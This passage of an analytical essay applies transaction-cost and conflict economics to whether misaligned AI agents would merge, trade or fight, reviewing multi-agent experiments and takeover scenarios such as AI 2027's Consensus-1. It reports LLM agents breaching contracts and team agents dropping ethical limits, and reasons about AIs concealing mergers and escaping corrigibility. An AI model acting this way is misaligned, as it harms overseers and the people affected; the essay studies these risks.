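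In this market, the cost of finding the right supplier, which is one part of a transaction cost, was high because the suppliers' estimates of their own abilities were unreliable. Independent agents might learn to bid better if they bore the losses from their mistakes. Here the operator paid all the running costs, and an overconfident model risked only internal credits.

### When a team of copies beats one agent

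*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger tests of teams. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Each team consisted of instances of one model, so the study comes close to measuring the coordination costs of an agent that grows by copying itself.

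In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated until they agreed. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let the workers exchange messages. Teams and single agents had the same limit on total reasoning steps. The table shows how far each team's success rate was above or below the single agent's.

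| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

Averaged across all the tasks and teams, using a team instead of a single agent barely changed performance. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another follows news and regulation and a third looks at operations. The planning tasks were harder to divide usefully. When the task was to build a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished in three steps. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe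 and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did useful work.

Coordination also used many tokens. Compared with a single agent, the overhead was 58 per cent for independent agents, 263 per cent for decentralised teams, 285 per cent for centralised ones and 515 per cent for hybrids. These agents had no conflicting interests, so the overhead supports Rohin Shah's suspicion that copies which agree on everything may still need a lot of effort to communicate a plan. Central checking helped limit errors. By one measure based on records of the agents' work, independent agents multiplied errors about 17 times and centralised teams about 4 times. But the gap was far smaller in simple failure rates, which were between 1.1 and 1.3 times a single agent's.

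Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern holds, a team that is worth using today may not be once the next model can do the same task alone. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations they held back to test it, but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. The teams had at most four agents, far fewer than the thousands of copies that Dai and Patel had in mind.

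*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) extends the question to larger teams that build applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination overhead dominated, and both use per agent and total use rose. This looks like the rising cost of organisation that Coase expected. However, the team size that minimises tokens per agent need not produce the best or cheapest application.

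### How a team can lose a rule that every member follows

Working in teams can also change what agents do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared single instances of its model Claude Opus 4.1 with teams of the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten tasks asked a consultancy for a proposal and were based on conduct that American federal agencies had taken action against. The other two asked a software team to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

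The researchers scored the consultancy's ethics against Anthropic's constitution, the published principles it trains Claude to follow. On the software tasks, they counted instances of recommended misinformation and missed sepsis. On average, teams did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one.

In one task, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer lending. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, calling it predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve people's finances instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, compared with 0.1 and 1.0 for the single agent.

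The researchers traced the difference to how the teams divided the work. An agent assigned to search the web or project revenue considered only that task, and any requirement that the manager had not written into the subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broader roles did raise ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then left those agents out of later messages, so whoever wrote the final proposal heard mostly from agents that had gone along with the plan.

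The software team's reviewers did not repair the damage. In one run, an agent designed a way of testing the recommender that would maximise misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the design without mentioning that the two conflicted. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and could not leave the ethics to another agent.

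Single agents also refused more tasks outright, and these refusals received perfect ethics scores. But when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, 78 per cent of the gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the teams 0.38 on average and the single agents 0.72.

The effect depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agentic work, the gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams. Changing the organisation's structure made little difference across 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents. Role division therefore removes a safeguard that some models seem to have only when they can see the whole task, rather than producing bad trade-offs by itself.

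This resembles an agency cost, but all the agents in the main comparison started with the same goal. The loss came from organising the work, so it is a governance cost, one that Dai's argument about loyal copies leaves out. It also complicates selective intervention, because a headquarters cannot overrule a division over a problem that nobody reports to it. A joint successor might have similar trouble. If it gave each of its copies one narrow job in chemistry, the star maps could be left out of its work even though every copy had the agreed goal. The experiment did not test that case, and its teams were pursuing a client's goal rather than unintended goals of their own.

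### Hold-up and broken contracts

Other experiments give the agents separate interests and let them deal with each other. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested hold-up directly. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer. This raised the machine's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000, but the machine was worth nothing to anyone else. After the seller decided whether to adapt it, the buyer usually made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

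Some pairs had an option contract, which gave the buyer the right to buy at $15,000. A strict option ruled out any other sale, while a renegotiable one let the buyer decline and offer its own price. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played both roles. The researchers compared them with people who played the same game for money in an earlier laboratory study by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz.

| Terms | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs |
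|---|---|---|
| No contract | 42% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23% | 0% (no buyer signed) |
| Renegotiable option | 67% | 0% |
| Strict option | 91% | 100% |

The AI sellers correctly expected the buyer to offer almost nothing once the money was spent. When the researchers asked buyers to price an adapted machine, most offered $1,000 or less. People seem to treat the price in a contract as a guide to what they deserve, so a human seller may reject an insulting offer, and a buyer who expects a rejection offers more. But all 768 AI sellers that the researchers asked about a low offer accepted it. The pattern barely changed when the prompts left out the instruction to maximise profit.

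Hold-up was therefore worse here than in the forecasting-system example, where the two agents split the quasi-rent equally. Much of the difference arose because only the buyer could make an offer. When the seller named the price, every seller adapted without a contract. The study measures investment lost for lack of protection, which is the loss that a merger or a better contract would have to prevent. It tested only single deals with no conversation, so it cannot show whether a long relationship would have protected the seller. The rules of the game also enforced the strict option. Between two agents with no court, nothing would stop the buyer from letting the option lapse and making a new offer anyway.

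*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) looked at longer contracts that the agents wrote themselves. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated as customers and suppliers in a catering business, with deliveries and payments spread over 11 weeks. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When prices and supplies were predictable, the contracts were fairly efficient. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that left both sides better off on average. The agents rarely wrote clauses for shortages or spoilage unless the researchers prompted them to, although such clauses should have taken them little effort to draft.

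The models also broke agreements with partners that kept their word, in 16 to 90 per cent of games depending on the model and its role. Among customers, GPT-5.6 Sol breached most often, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. This is an example of the last-deal problem, since the customer had no future business to protect. Easier contracts did not make the agents more honest. Forbidding breaches, or telling the agents that they would deal with each other again, reduced the breach rate to between 3 and 13 per cent. The result shows how much these agents needed enforcement when they were told only to maximise their own payoff, but not what enforcement would cost.

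Copies of one model do not necessarily treat each other any better. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six older models play a board game, each against another instance of itself. Players crossed coloured squares by using chips of the same colour, and on many boards they needed chips that only the other player had. They could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but nothing bound them to do it. Qwen-3-30B failed to keep 94 per cent of these promises, sometimes because it had run out of chips, while Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep about 1 per cent. Because each instance had its own score to maximise, two instances of the same model were separate agents, as the story of Anna and Betty would suggest.

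Contracts that a program carried out automatically raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract and 79 per cent with an automatic one, but only 46 per cent with one in ordinary language, which another model had to interpret at each move. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and players usually needed further trades to finish. Ordinary-language contracts lowered the success rate because they discouraged players from filling the gaps by trading: players proposed fewer trades and often gave the contract as the reason for refusing one.

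These results also depend on the rules of the market. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents and their payoffs the same and varied only how they traded, for instance through a central auction or by bargaining in pairs. The change in trading rules affected outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did. So no experiment can supply a single transaction cost for a given pair of agents.

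### Doing a task or buying it

A few studies come closer to Coase's question. *COALESCE* (2025) describes agents that compare the cost of doing a task with the cost of outsourcing it, and reports savings of more than 30 per cent in its simulations. It treats the close link between outsourcing and savings as confirmation of transaction-cost theory. But if the simulated agents outsource whenever that looks cheaper, the simulation's design almost guarantees this link.

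*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested trade among 25 agents built on five small models. The agents had different skills and were given real tasks, such as editing documents and querying data. In one condition each agent did its own tasks, and in the other it had to put them out to bid. Trade produced 1.58 times as much surplus (the value of the work minus the cost of computing) per completed task.

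Bidding, choosing a supplier and judging the work used so many tokens that a contract for a single task was not worth making, so each contract covered ten similar tasks. This is a fairly direct measurement of a transaction cost, and shows that agents still have to think about a deal even when sending messages is almost free. Buyers had to pay only half the agreed price, and could decide on the other half after seeing the result. They underpaid suppliers for 14 per cent of adequate work, partly because they were poor at telling middling work from bad. When Liu and colleagues revealed which model each agent ran on, trade between different model families fell sharply, with no gain in quality.

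The gains from trade in this experiment are partly due to a rule that agents could not pass on their skills. In practice, an agent might copy the file that holds a skill and stop buying, an option the study leaves out. The researchers also assigned the whole group to either making or buying, so no agent chose between them.

*CoopEval* (2026) includes an arrangement a little more like a merger, in which agents hand over some decisions to a mediator they have chosen together. Each agent designs a mediator that would make moves on the players' behalf, following a plan that everyone can read in advance, and the agents vote on which design to use. The agents keep their own goals, though, and give up only moves in a game, whereas the parents in Dai's proposal would give up everything they control.

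None of these studies tests the choice between merging and trading, because the researchers decided which agents would work under a manager, trade or work alone. Most of the teams ran on one developer's models, and their goals came from prompts that lasted only as long as the task. A closer test would give two agents conflicting goals and resources that they keep from one task to the next, then let them trade, train copies for the missing skill, or design a successor and hand everything over to it. The agents would also need a way to check the successor's goals, which researchers do not yet have.

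## When misaligned agents would merge, trade or fight

Without such an experiment, predictions about whether AI agents would merge or trade have to come from theory. The table lists seven conditions that should matter and which outcome each one favors. The entries are inferences from the economics of firms and from Dai's argument about merging.

| Condition | Pushes towards | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More investment that is specific to one partner | Merger or copying | A partner can reopen the terms once the money is spent |
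| A successor that is easier to check | Merger | Checking costs less, and a hidden fault is less likely |
| Delivered work that is easier to check | Trade | The buyer can ignore the seller's motives |
| More conflict between goals | Trade, or fighting if there is little to trade | A compromise is worth less to both sides |
| A longer relationship | Trade on trust at first, then merger or copying | Future business deters cheating, and upfront costs have longer to pay off |
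| An outside enforcer | Trade | Binding contracts protect investments without a merger |
| More unequal power | Taking, or a settlement on the stronger agent's terms | The weaker agent cannot make taking expensive |

If neither of two agents can tell what a merged successor would do, they will prefer a long contract or copies that can do the partner's work, even if they depend on each other completely. Being unable to check the successor can therefore rule out a merger whatever the other conditions are.

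With figures like those in the earlier examples, a longer relationship first makes trade on trust possible and later makes merger worthwhile. In those examples, an agent did better by being honest once it expected six more deals, while merging took about 19 weeks to become cheaper than buying.

An enforcer could also help agents merge, by making sure that both hand over what they promised. But merging agents need this help once, while trading agents need it for every deal, so on balance an enforcer should make trade more likely.

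It is hard to say how much the goals of misaligned agents would conflict. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if training in effect picks goals at random from the many that would produce good performance, two misaligned AIs will probably have different ones. One reader asked why this should be obvious, and another suggested that an AI might expect other misaligned AIs to reach similar values on reflection. Redwood also expects many such AIs either to care about themselves in particular or to be unsure what they would value on reflection. An unsure agent has a reason to prefer trade to a merger, because a merger would fix the weight on a goal it might later revise.

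### Standard computing power

Agent A has idle machines tonight, and agent B needs more machines than it has. A dozen other agents could sell B the same hours, and B can test a seller by including a few jobs whose answers it already knows. If finding and testing a seller costs 0.5 per purchase, a merger that costs 200 would have to replace 400 purchases to break even. Copying doesn't help, because B's copies would need machines too. The two agents should therefore trade, even without a court, because if B pays by the minute, neither side can steal more than a minute's worth.

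The prediction changes if B wants to run copies of itself on A's machines. The owner of a machine may be able to read what runs on it, so A could steal B's weights, and test jobs would not reveal the theft. B would probably rent machines for routine calculations and keep its own weights on hardware it controls.

### A shared laboratory

The chemistry agent and an agent that collects new alloys plan to build a laboratory together. The instruments will suit only these two agents' methods, so once the laboratory exists, each can threaten to walk away. The laboratory can run 100 experiments a week. Each agent values each of its own experiments at 1 and each of the other's at 0.8, because most experiments teach both agents something. An equal split is worth 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90 to each agent, compared with 50 if their goals had nothing in common.

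Related goals reduce the harm from a bad merger. If the successor's weights turned out wrong and it ran 70 experiments for one goal and 30 for the other, the losing parent would get 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 86, only 4 less than it expected. With unrelated goals it would lose 20. But related goals also reduce the harm from cheating between traders, since a partner that diverts ten experiments to its own use does 2 units of harm instead of 10. Similar goals therefore make both arrangements safer and aren't by themselves a reason to merge. The reason to merge in this case is the specialised laboratory, because separate owners would have to bargain over it again whenever plans changed.

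If a joint venture costs 12 a year in bargaining and inspection, and a merger costs 60 once and then 2 a year, the merger recovers its upfront cost in six years. A 5 per cent chance of a fault that costs 1,000 would add an expected 50 to the upfront cost and extend the recovery time to 11 years. Related goals protect each parent against a successor that favours the other, but not against one that ends up with unrelated goals.

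Two such agents would probably begin with a joint venture. They might later merge if they expected the laboratory to last and could check the successor. They could also stay separate in everything else and build a narrow system to run only the laboratory on agreed terms, because a fault in that system would put much less at risk than a fault in a merged successor.

### Opposed goals and no enforcer

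If one agent wants a desert covered with solar panels and another wants it left bare, anything that helps one harms the other. If both value every square kilometre equally, a successor would do what the parent with the greater weight wanted, so the other parent has no reason to merge unless not merging would be worse.

They may still find something to trade. If the first agent cares more about the sunny south and the second about the north, where rare plants grow, they can divide the desert. They might also exchange things unrelated to the desert. But with no enforcer, each has to consider what the other will do when a large prize is at stake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the danger of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many deals and then defects when the stakes are highest. The paper adds that a stronger agent is better able to find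 and exploit a flaw in its partner. Wyse and colleagues found that the models in their board game did badly when the two players' positions were unequal.

The most likely peaceful outcome is therefore a series of small trades between agents that guard their own property. They may also fight, because they share almost no interest beyond avoiding the losses a fight would bring.

### When taking is cheaper than buying

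Coase's comparison assumes that property is secure, so a firm can buy from a supplier or buy the supplier itself, but it does not steal the supplier's goods. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer complained that economists had studied production and exchange but neglected the other way to make a living, taking what others produce. He observed that one can win a race by running faster or by tripping the opponent.

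The possibility of seizure affects trade even if nobody seizes anything. Suppose B's machines are worth 70 to B and 100 to A. In an ordinary market they would sell for between 70 and 100. If A could seize them at a cost of 60, it would pay no more than 60, and B would be better off accepting even a low price than losing the machines for nothing. B might instead spend 10 on defences that raise the cost of seizure above 100. A would then have no reason to attack, and the price would return to its ordinary range. B's spending on defence is therefore a cost of making trade possible.

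In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) treat the costs of conflict and enforcement as an important part of transaction costs. They argue that prices depend on relative power as well as on what people want and own, and that enforcement costs can prevent exchange altogether. In one of their models, trade can do harm. Two groups share a country where land yields oil and workers make either butter or guns. Some of the land is insecure, and the groups divide it in proportion to their guns.

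In an example with invented figures, a country has 100 units of land, all of it insecure, and 100 units of labour. People spend half their income on oil and half on butter. Without foreign trade, a unit of oil costs two thirds of a unit of butter. The groups put a third of their labour into guns, and the country consumes 100 oil and 67 butter. Then foreigners offer one unit of butter for each unit of oil. This makes the land more worth fighting over, so the groups put half their labour into guns. They sell 25 oil abroad and consume 75 of each good. They have gained 8 butter but lost 25 oil, which leaves them worse off than before trade.

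For AI agents, the disputed resource could be computing clusters instead of land. If outside buyers bid up the price of machine time, two agents with insecure claims to the same cluster would spend more on attacking and guarding it. More trade with the rest of the world would then leave them with less to spend on their goals.

### Why known strength can prevent a fight

An agent that could win a fight may not start one, because the winner suffers losses too. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they could agree beforehand on something close to the likely result and avoid the losses of war. The lack of a higher authority to stop them doesn't explain why they choose the more destructive way to settle a dispute.

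*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a simple version of the bargain. If A would win everything with probability *p*, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the stakes, A can expect a share of *p*(1 − *d*) from a fight. With 100 machines at stake, *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2, A expects 56 machines and B expects 24. Any split that gives A between 56 and 76 is better for both than fighting. If B makes a single offer, it can offer 56 and keep 44, gaining all 20 machines that the fight would have destroyed. When both sides know their relative strength, they settle, even though the weaker side may dislike the terms.

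The bargain can fail if only A knows how strong it is. Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, so A would need either 40 or 64 machines to stay peaceful. An offer of 64 always succeeds and leaves B with 36. An offer of 40 leaves B with 60 if A is weak, but leads to a fight worth 16 to B if A is strong, for an average of 38. B therefore offers 40 and accepts an even chance of a fight. A's claim to be strong would not persuade B, because A would make the same claim if it were weak. AI agents that could inspect each other reliably would avoid many such fights, if inspection did not expose a weakness to attack.

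Agents with complete information may still fight if they can't make binding promises. Suppose two evenly matched agents, A and B, contest 100 machines for ten years, and a fight would permanently destroy 20 of them. From next year, A would have a 90% chance of winning a fight. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 machines for ten years, which gives it an expected 400 machine-years. If B waits, A can demand at least 72 machines in every later year, because it could expect that many from a fight, and B is left with at most 28. Even if A lets B use all 100 machines this year, B gets at most 100 + 9 × 28 = 352 machine-years. B therefore attacks now, even though a lasting equal split would give each agent 500, because A has no way to commit to that split.

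Powell found that large, rapid shifts of power like this one lie behind several causes of war that seem different. One is bargaining over something that confers power, such as strategic territory. Computing power would be especially hard for AI agents to bargain over, because an agent that gives up machines to keep the peace strengthens its rival for the next negotiation.

Drawing lots does not solve the problem either. In Dai's example, country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and avoid the losses of a war. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, and B's chance of survival would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

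Powell's other explanation is that keeping the peace can tie up more resources than a fight would destroy. If two equal agents have 50 machines each and must each keep 15 on guard for as long as both exist, each has 35 left for useful work. A fight would give each an even chance of having 80 machines and no further need for guards, which is worth 40 on average, so both would rather fight.

Powell wrote about states, but the reasoning also suggests when misaligned agents would most want to merge. A successor with equal weights would make the ten-year split permanent and free all 30 machines from guard duty, so the conditions that make a fight likely also make a merger more valuable. But building and checking a successor takes time, and an agent that is losing ground may attack before the work is finished.

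### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, includes a merger of this kind in one of its two endings. An American company runs Agent-5, and its Chinese rival runs DeepCent-2. Both AIs are misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and each helps its own government build new weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them. The governments believe Consensus-1 will serve their people, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals and exterminates humanity in 2030.

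The scenario openly assumes that a successor will be easy to check, which removes the main obstacles to merging. It says that designing an AI to carry out a compromise is impossible today but will be easy once somebody works out how to align superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person. Agent-5 has already benefited from such progress, since its predecessor worked out how its own network functioned and rewrote much of it as readable code.

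To safeguard the handover, the two sides also replace their AIs gradually while each watches the other. If each side has 100 data centres and one turns against the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, its remaining 70 face the 30 it has already switched and its rival's 100. But a side that starts with 150 against 100 keeps the larger force until a sixth of its data centres have switched, so the plan still needs terms that the stronger side prefers to a fight.

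Consensus-1 also depends on human institutions, because the replacement takes place under international monitoring, which most agents hiding from their developers could not arrange. The scenario gives little detail on how the AIs agreed how much weight each one's goals would get. It calls the Earth afterwards "Agent-4's version of utopia" (Agent-4 was Agent-5's predecessor) and doesn't mention what DeepCent-2 received.

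The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes two other arrangements. In the first, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and joins forces with the Chinese AI, here called Deep-1. The story compares this to a corporate merger, but the two AIs keep their own goals, so it is closer to a joint venture. Each would like to cooperate until it could seize power alone and then defect, but neither ever becomes strong enough, so they remain partners.

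Later the two AIs bargain with Elara-3, an American AI that shares its makers' goals. The Chinese AI, by then Deep-2, gets half of outer space, and the other two get a quarter each. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a stronger government. The two misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they get three quarters of space between them because Elara-3 wants to prevent deaths and prefers a small certain share to a gamble. An aligned AI could be at a disadvantage in bargaining because it cares about the people a war would kill.

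In this version, Consensus-1 enforces the agreement and its parents survive. To set it up, the world shuts down about 90 per cent of its AI computing power for the first few months, and it takes nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. The author first tried other endings, including one without Consensus-1, and ran into problems with them, but admits this may have been a lack of imagination. The author also thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model. The two scenarios help identify what such a deal would need, but they provide no evidence of how likely it is.

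### Would AIs keep laws that protect people?

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson suggested choosing future robots as one would choose a country to retire to. A retiree would care mainly about whether the people there respected property, and would not worry much about those people's opinions or pick a country whose people were weak or stupid. Hanson hoped that AIs vastly more capable than people would "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as with humans. People could then live comfortably on their savings. A later essay, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, states explicitly that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights are secure in the future.

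Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so work to preserve human institutions into the age of AI would probably be futile. This argument holds only if AIs would in fact merge. Agents that cannot check a merged successor, or that want opposite things, will stay separate and need some rules for trade.

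Those rules might still leave people out. One commenter on Dai's post pointed to the European powers, which fought one another constantly but divided up Africa more or less peacefully. An African or Native American leader who expected to benefit from the laws that Europeans kept among themselves would have been disastrously wrong.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, gave a fuller defence of Hanson's hope in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must first recruit a majority, weighted by power, and each person they approach may report them. Those who join must worry that the next majority will rob them. Neither deterrent depends on human kindness, so both might work among AIs.

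Grace's argument fails if one agent outweighs all the rest, and it is weaker if a few agents hold most of the power. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs hold 90 per cent of power and people hold 10 per cent. Six AIs must then combine to form a majority. If the ten merge into three equal blocs, two blocs are enough, and if they merge into one, it needs no allies. Mergers can therefore weaken the protection of law long before they produce a singleton. Grace also warns against a clear line between humans and AIs, because conspirators could agree to rob everyone on one side of it without setting a precedent for robbing one another. Separate legal systems for people and AIs would create such a line.

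According to the forum discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, Hanson finds it implausible that all AIs would merge. The discussion also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because people cannot reason reliably about such systems' code. If he is right, people would benefit little from the AIs staying separate.

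Governments could affect the choice by deciding which agreements courts will enforce. Agents that can sue over a broken contract have less reason to merge and more reason to keep the courts running. This is an inference from the table, and it applies only to agents willing to operate openly.

### An AI that accepts shutdown

Dai also inferred that *corrigible* AIs might lose out to rivals that could merge freely. Some researchers want to build corrigible AIs, which let people shut down or change them and any successors they build. It seemed to Dai that such an AI could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. If people could shut down the merged successor, they could also end the other AI's project. If they could not, the corrigible AI would have broken its own rule by building it.

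The conflict may not always prevent a merger, because the other parent might accept some risk of shutdown. If its resources are worth 100 to it without a merger and 110 in a joint successor, it should still agree at a 5 per cent chance of shutdown, which reduces the value of merging to 104.5, but refuse at 10 per cent, which reduces it to 99. A misaligned agent would usually expect a high risk, since people who discovered its goals would want to shut down anything that pursued them.

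A corrigible AI that does not merge can still trade, so it loses at most what merging would have saved over trading. That saving is very small for standard computing power but may be large for a shared laboratory. Corrigible AIs that answer to the same people could also merge with one another. The restriction has a benefit too, because an AI that could escape human control by merging would not be corrigible.

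### Would people see it coming?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett agrees that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people can, but expects the ability to improve gradually. Today's AIs cannot merge. If progress is gradual, people should see power concentrate in fewer and fewer agents. They could notice the harm before it became extreme and pull back if it grew too severe. Barnett also thinks that people will hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans, so the problem of flawless coordination would not arise while people were still in charge.

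That last point is less comforting than the rest, since people would have to live with what came afterwards. Here Barnett argues that even powerful agents usually find it more efficient to work within a legal system than to go to war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) offers some support for slow progress. It suggests that advanced AIs may solve human cooperation problems and then face more complex ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

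One critic argued that gradual improvement could still end with AIs that act as a single agent. Barnett replied that people would have time to respond. But mergers need not increase gradually just because ability does. Suppose the cost of checking a successor starts at 60 and falls by 10 per cent a year, while a merger saves each pair of agents 40. No pair merges for three years. In the fourth, the cost drops to about 39, and merging becomes worthwhile for every such pair at the same time. Researchers would have some warning if they tracked the cost of checking rather than only counting mergers.

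Misaligned agents would also have good reason to conceal a merger. In *AI 2027*, the governments see the merger happen but mistake it for a peace treaty. Even people who recognized a merger might not stop it, because stopping one country's agents from merging would do little to stop another's. If Dai is right that countries run by a single AGI would outgrow the rest, each government also has a reason to let its own agents merge.
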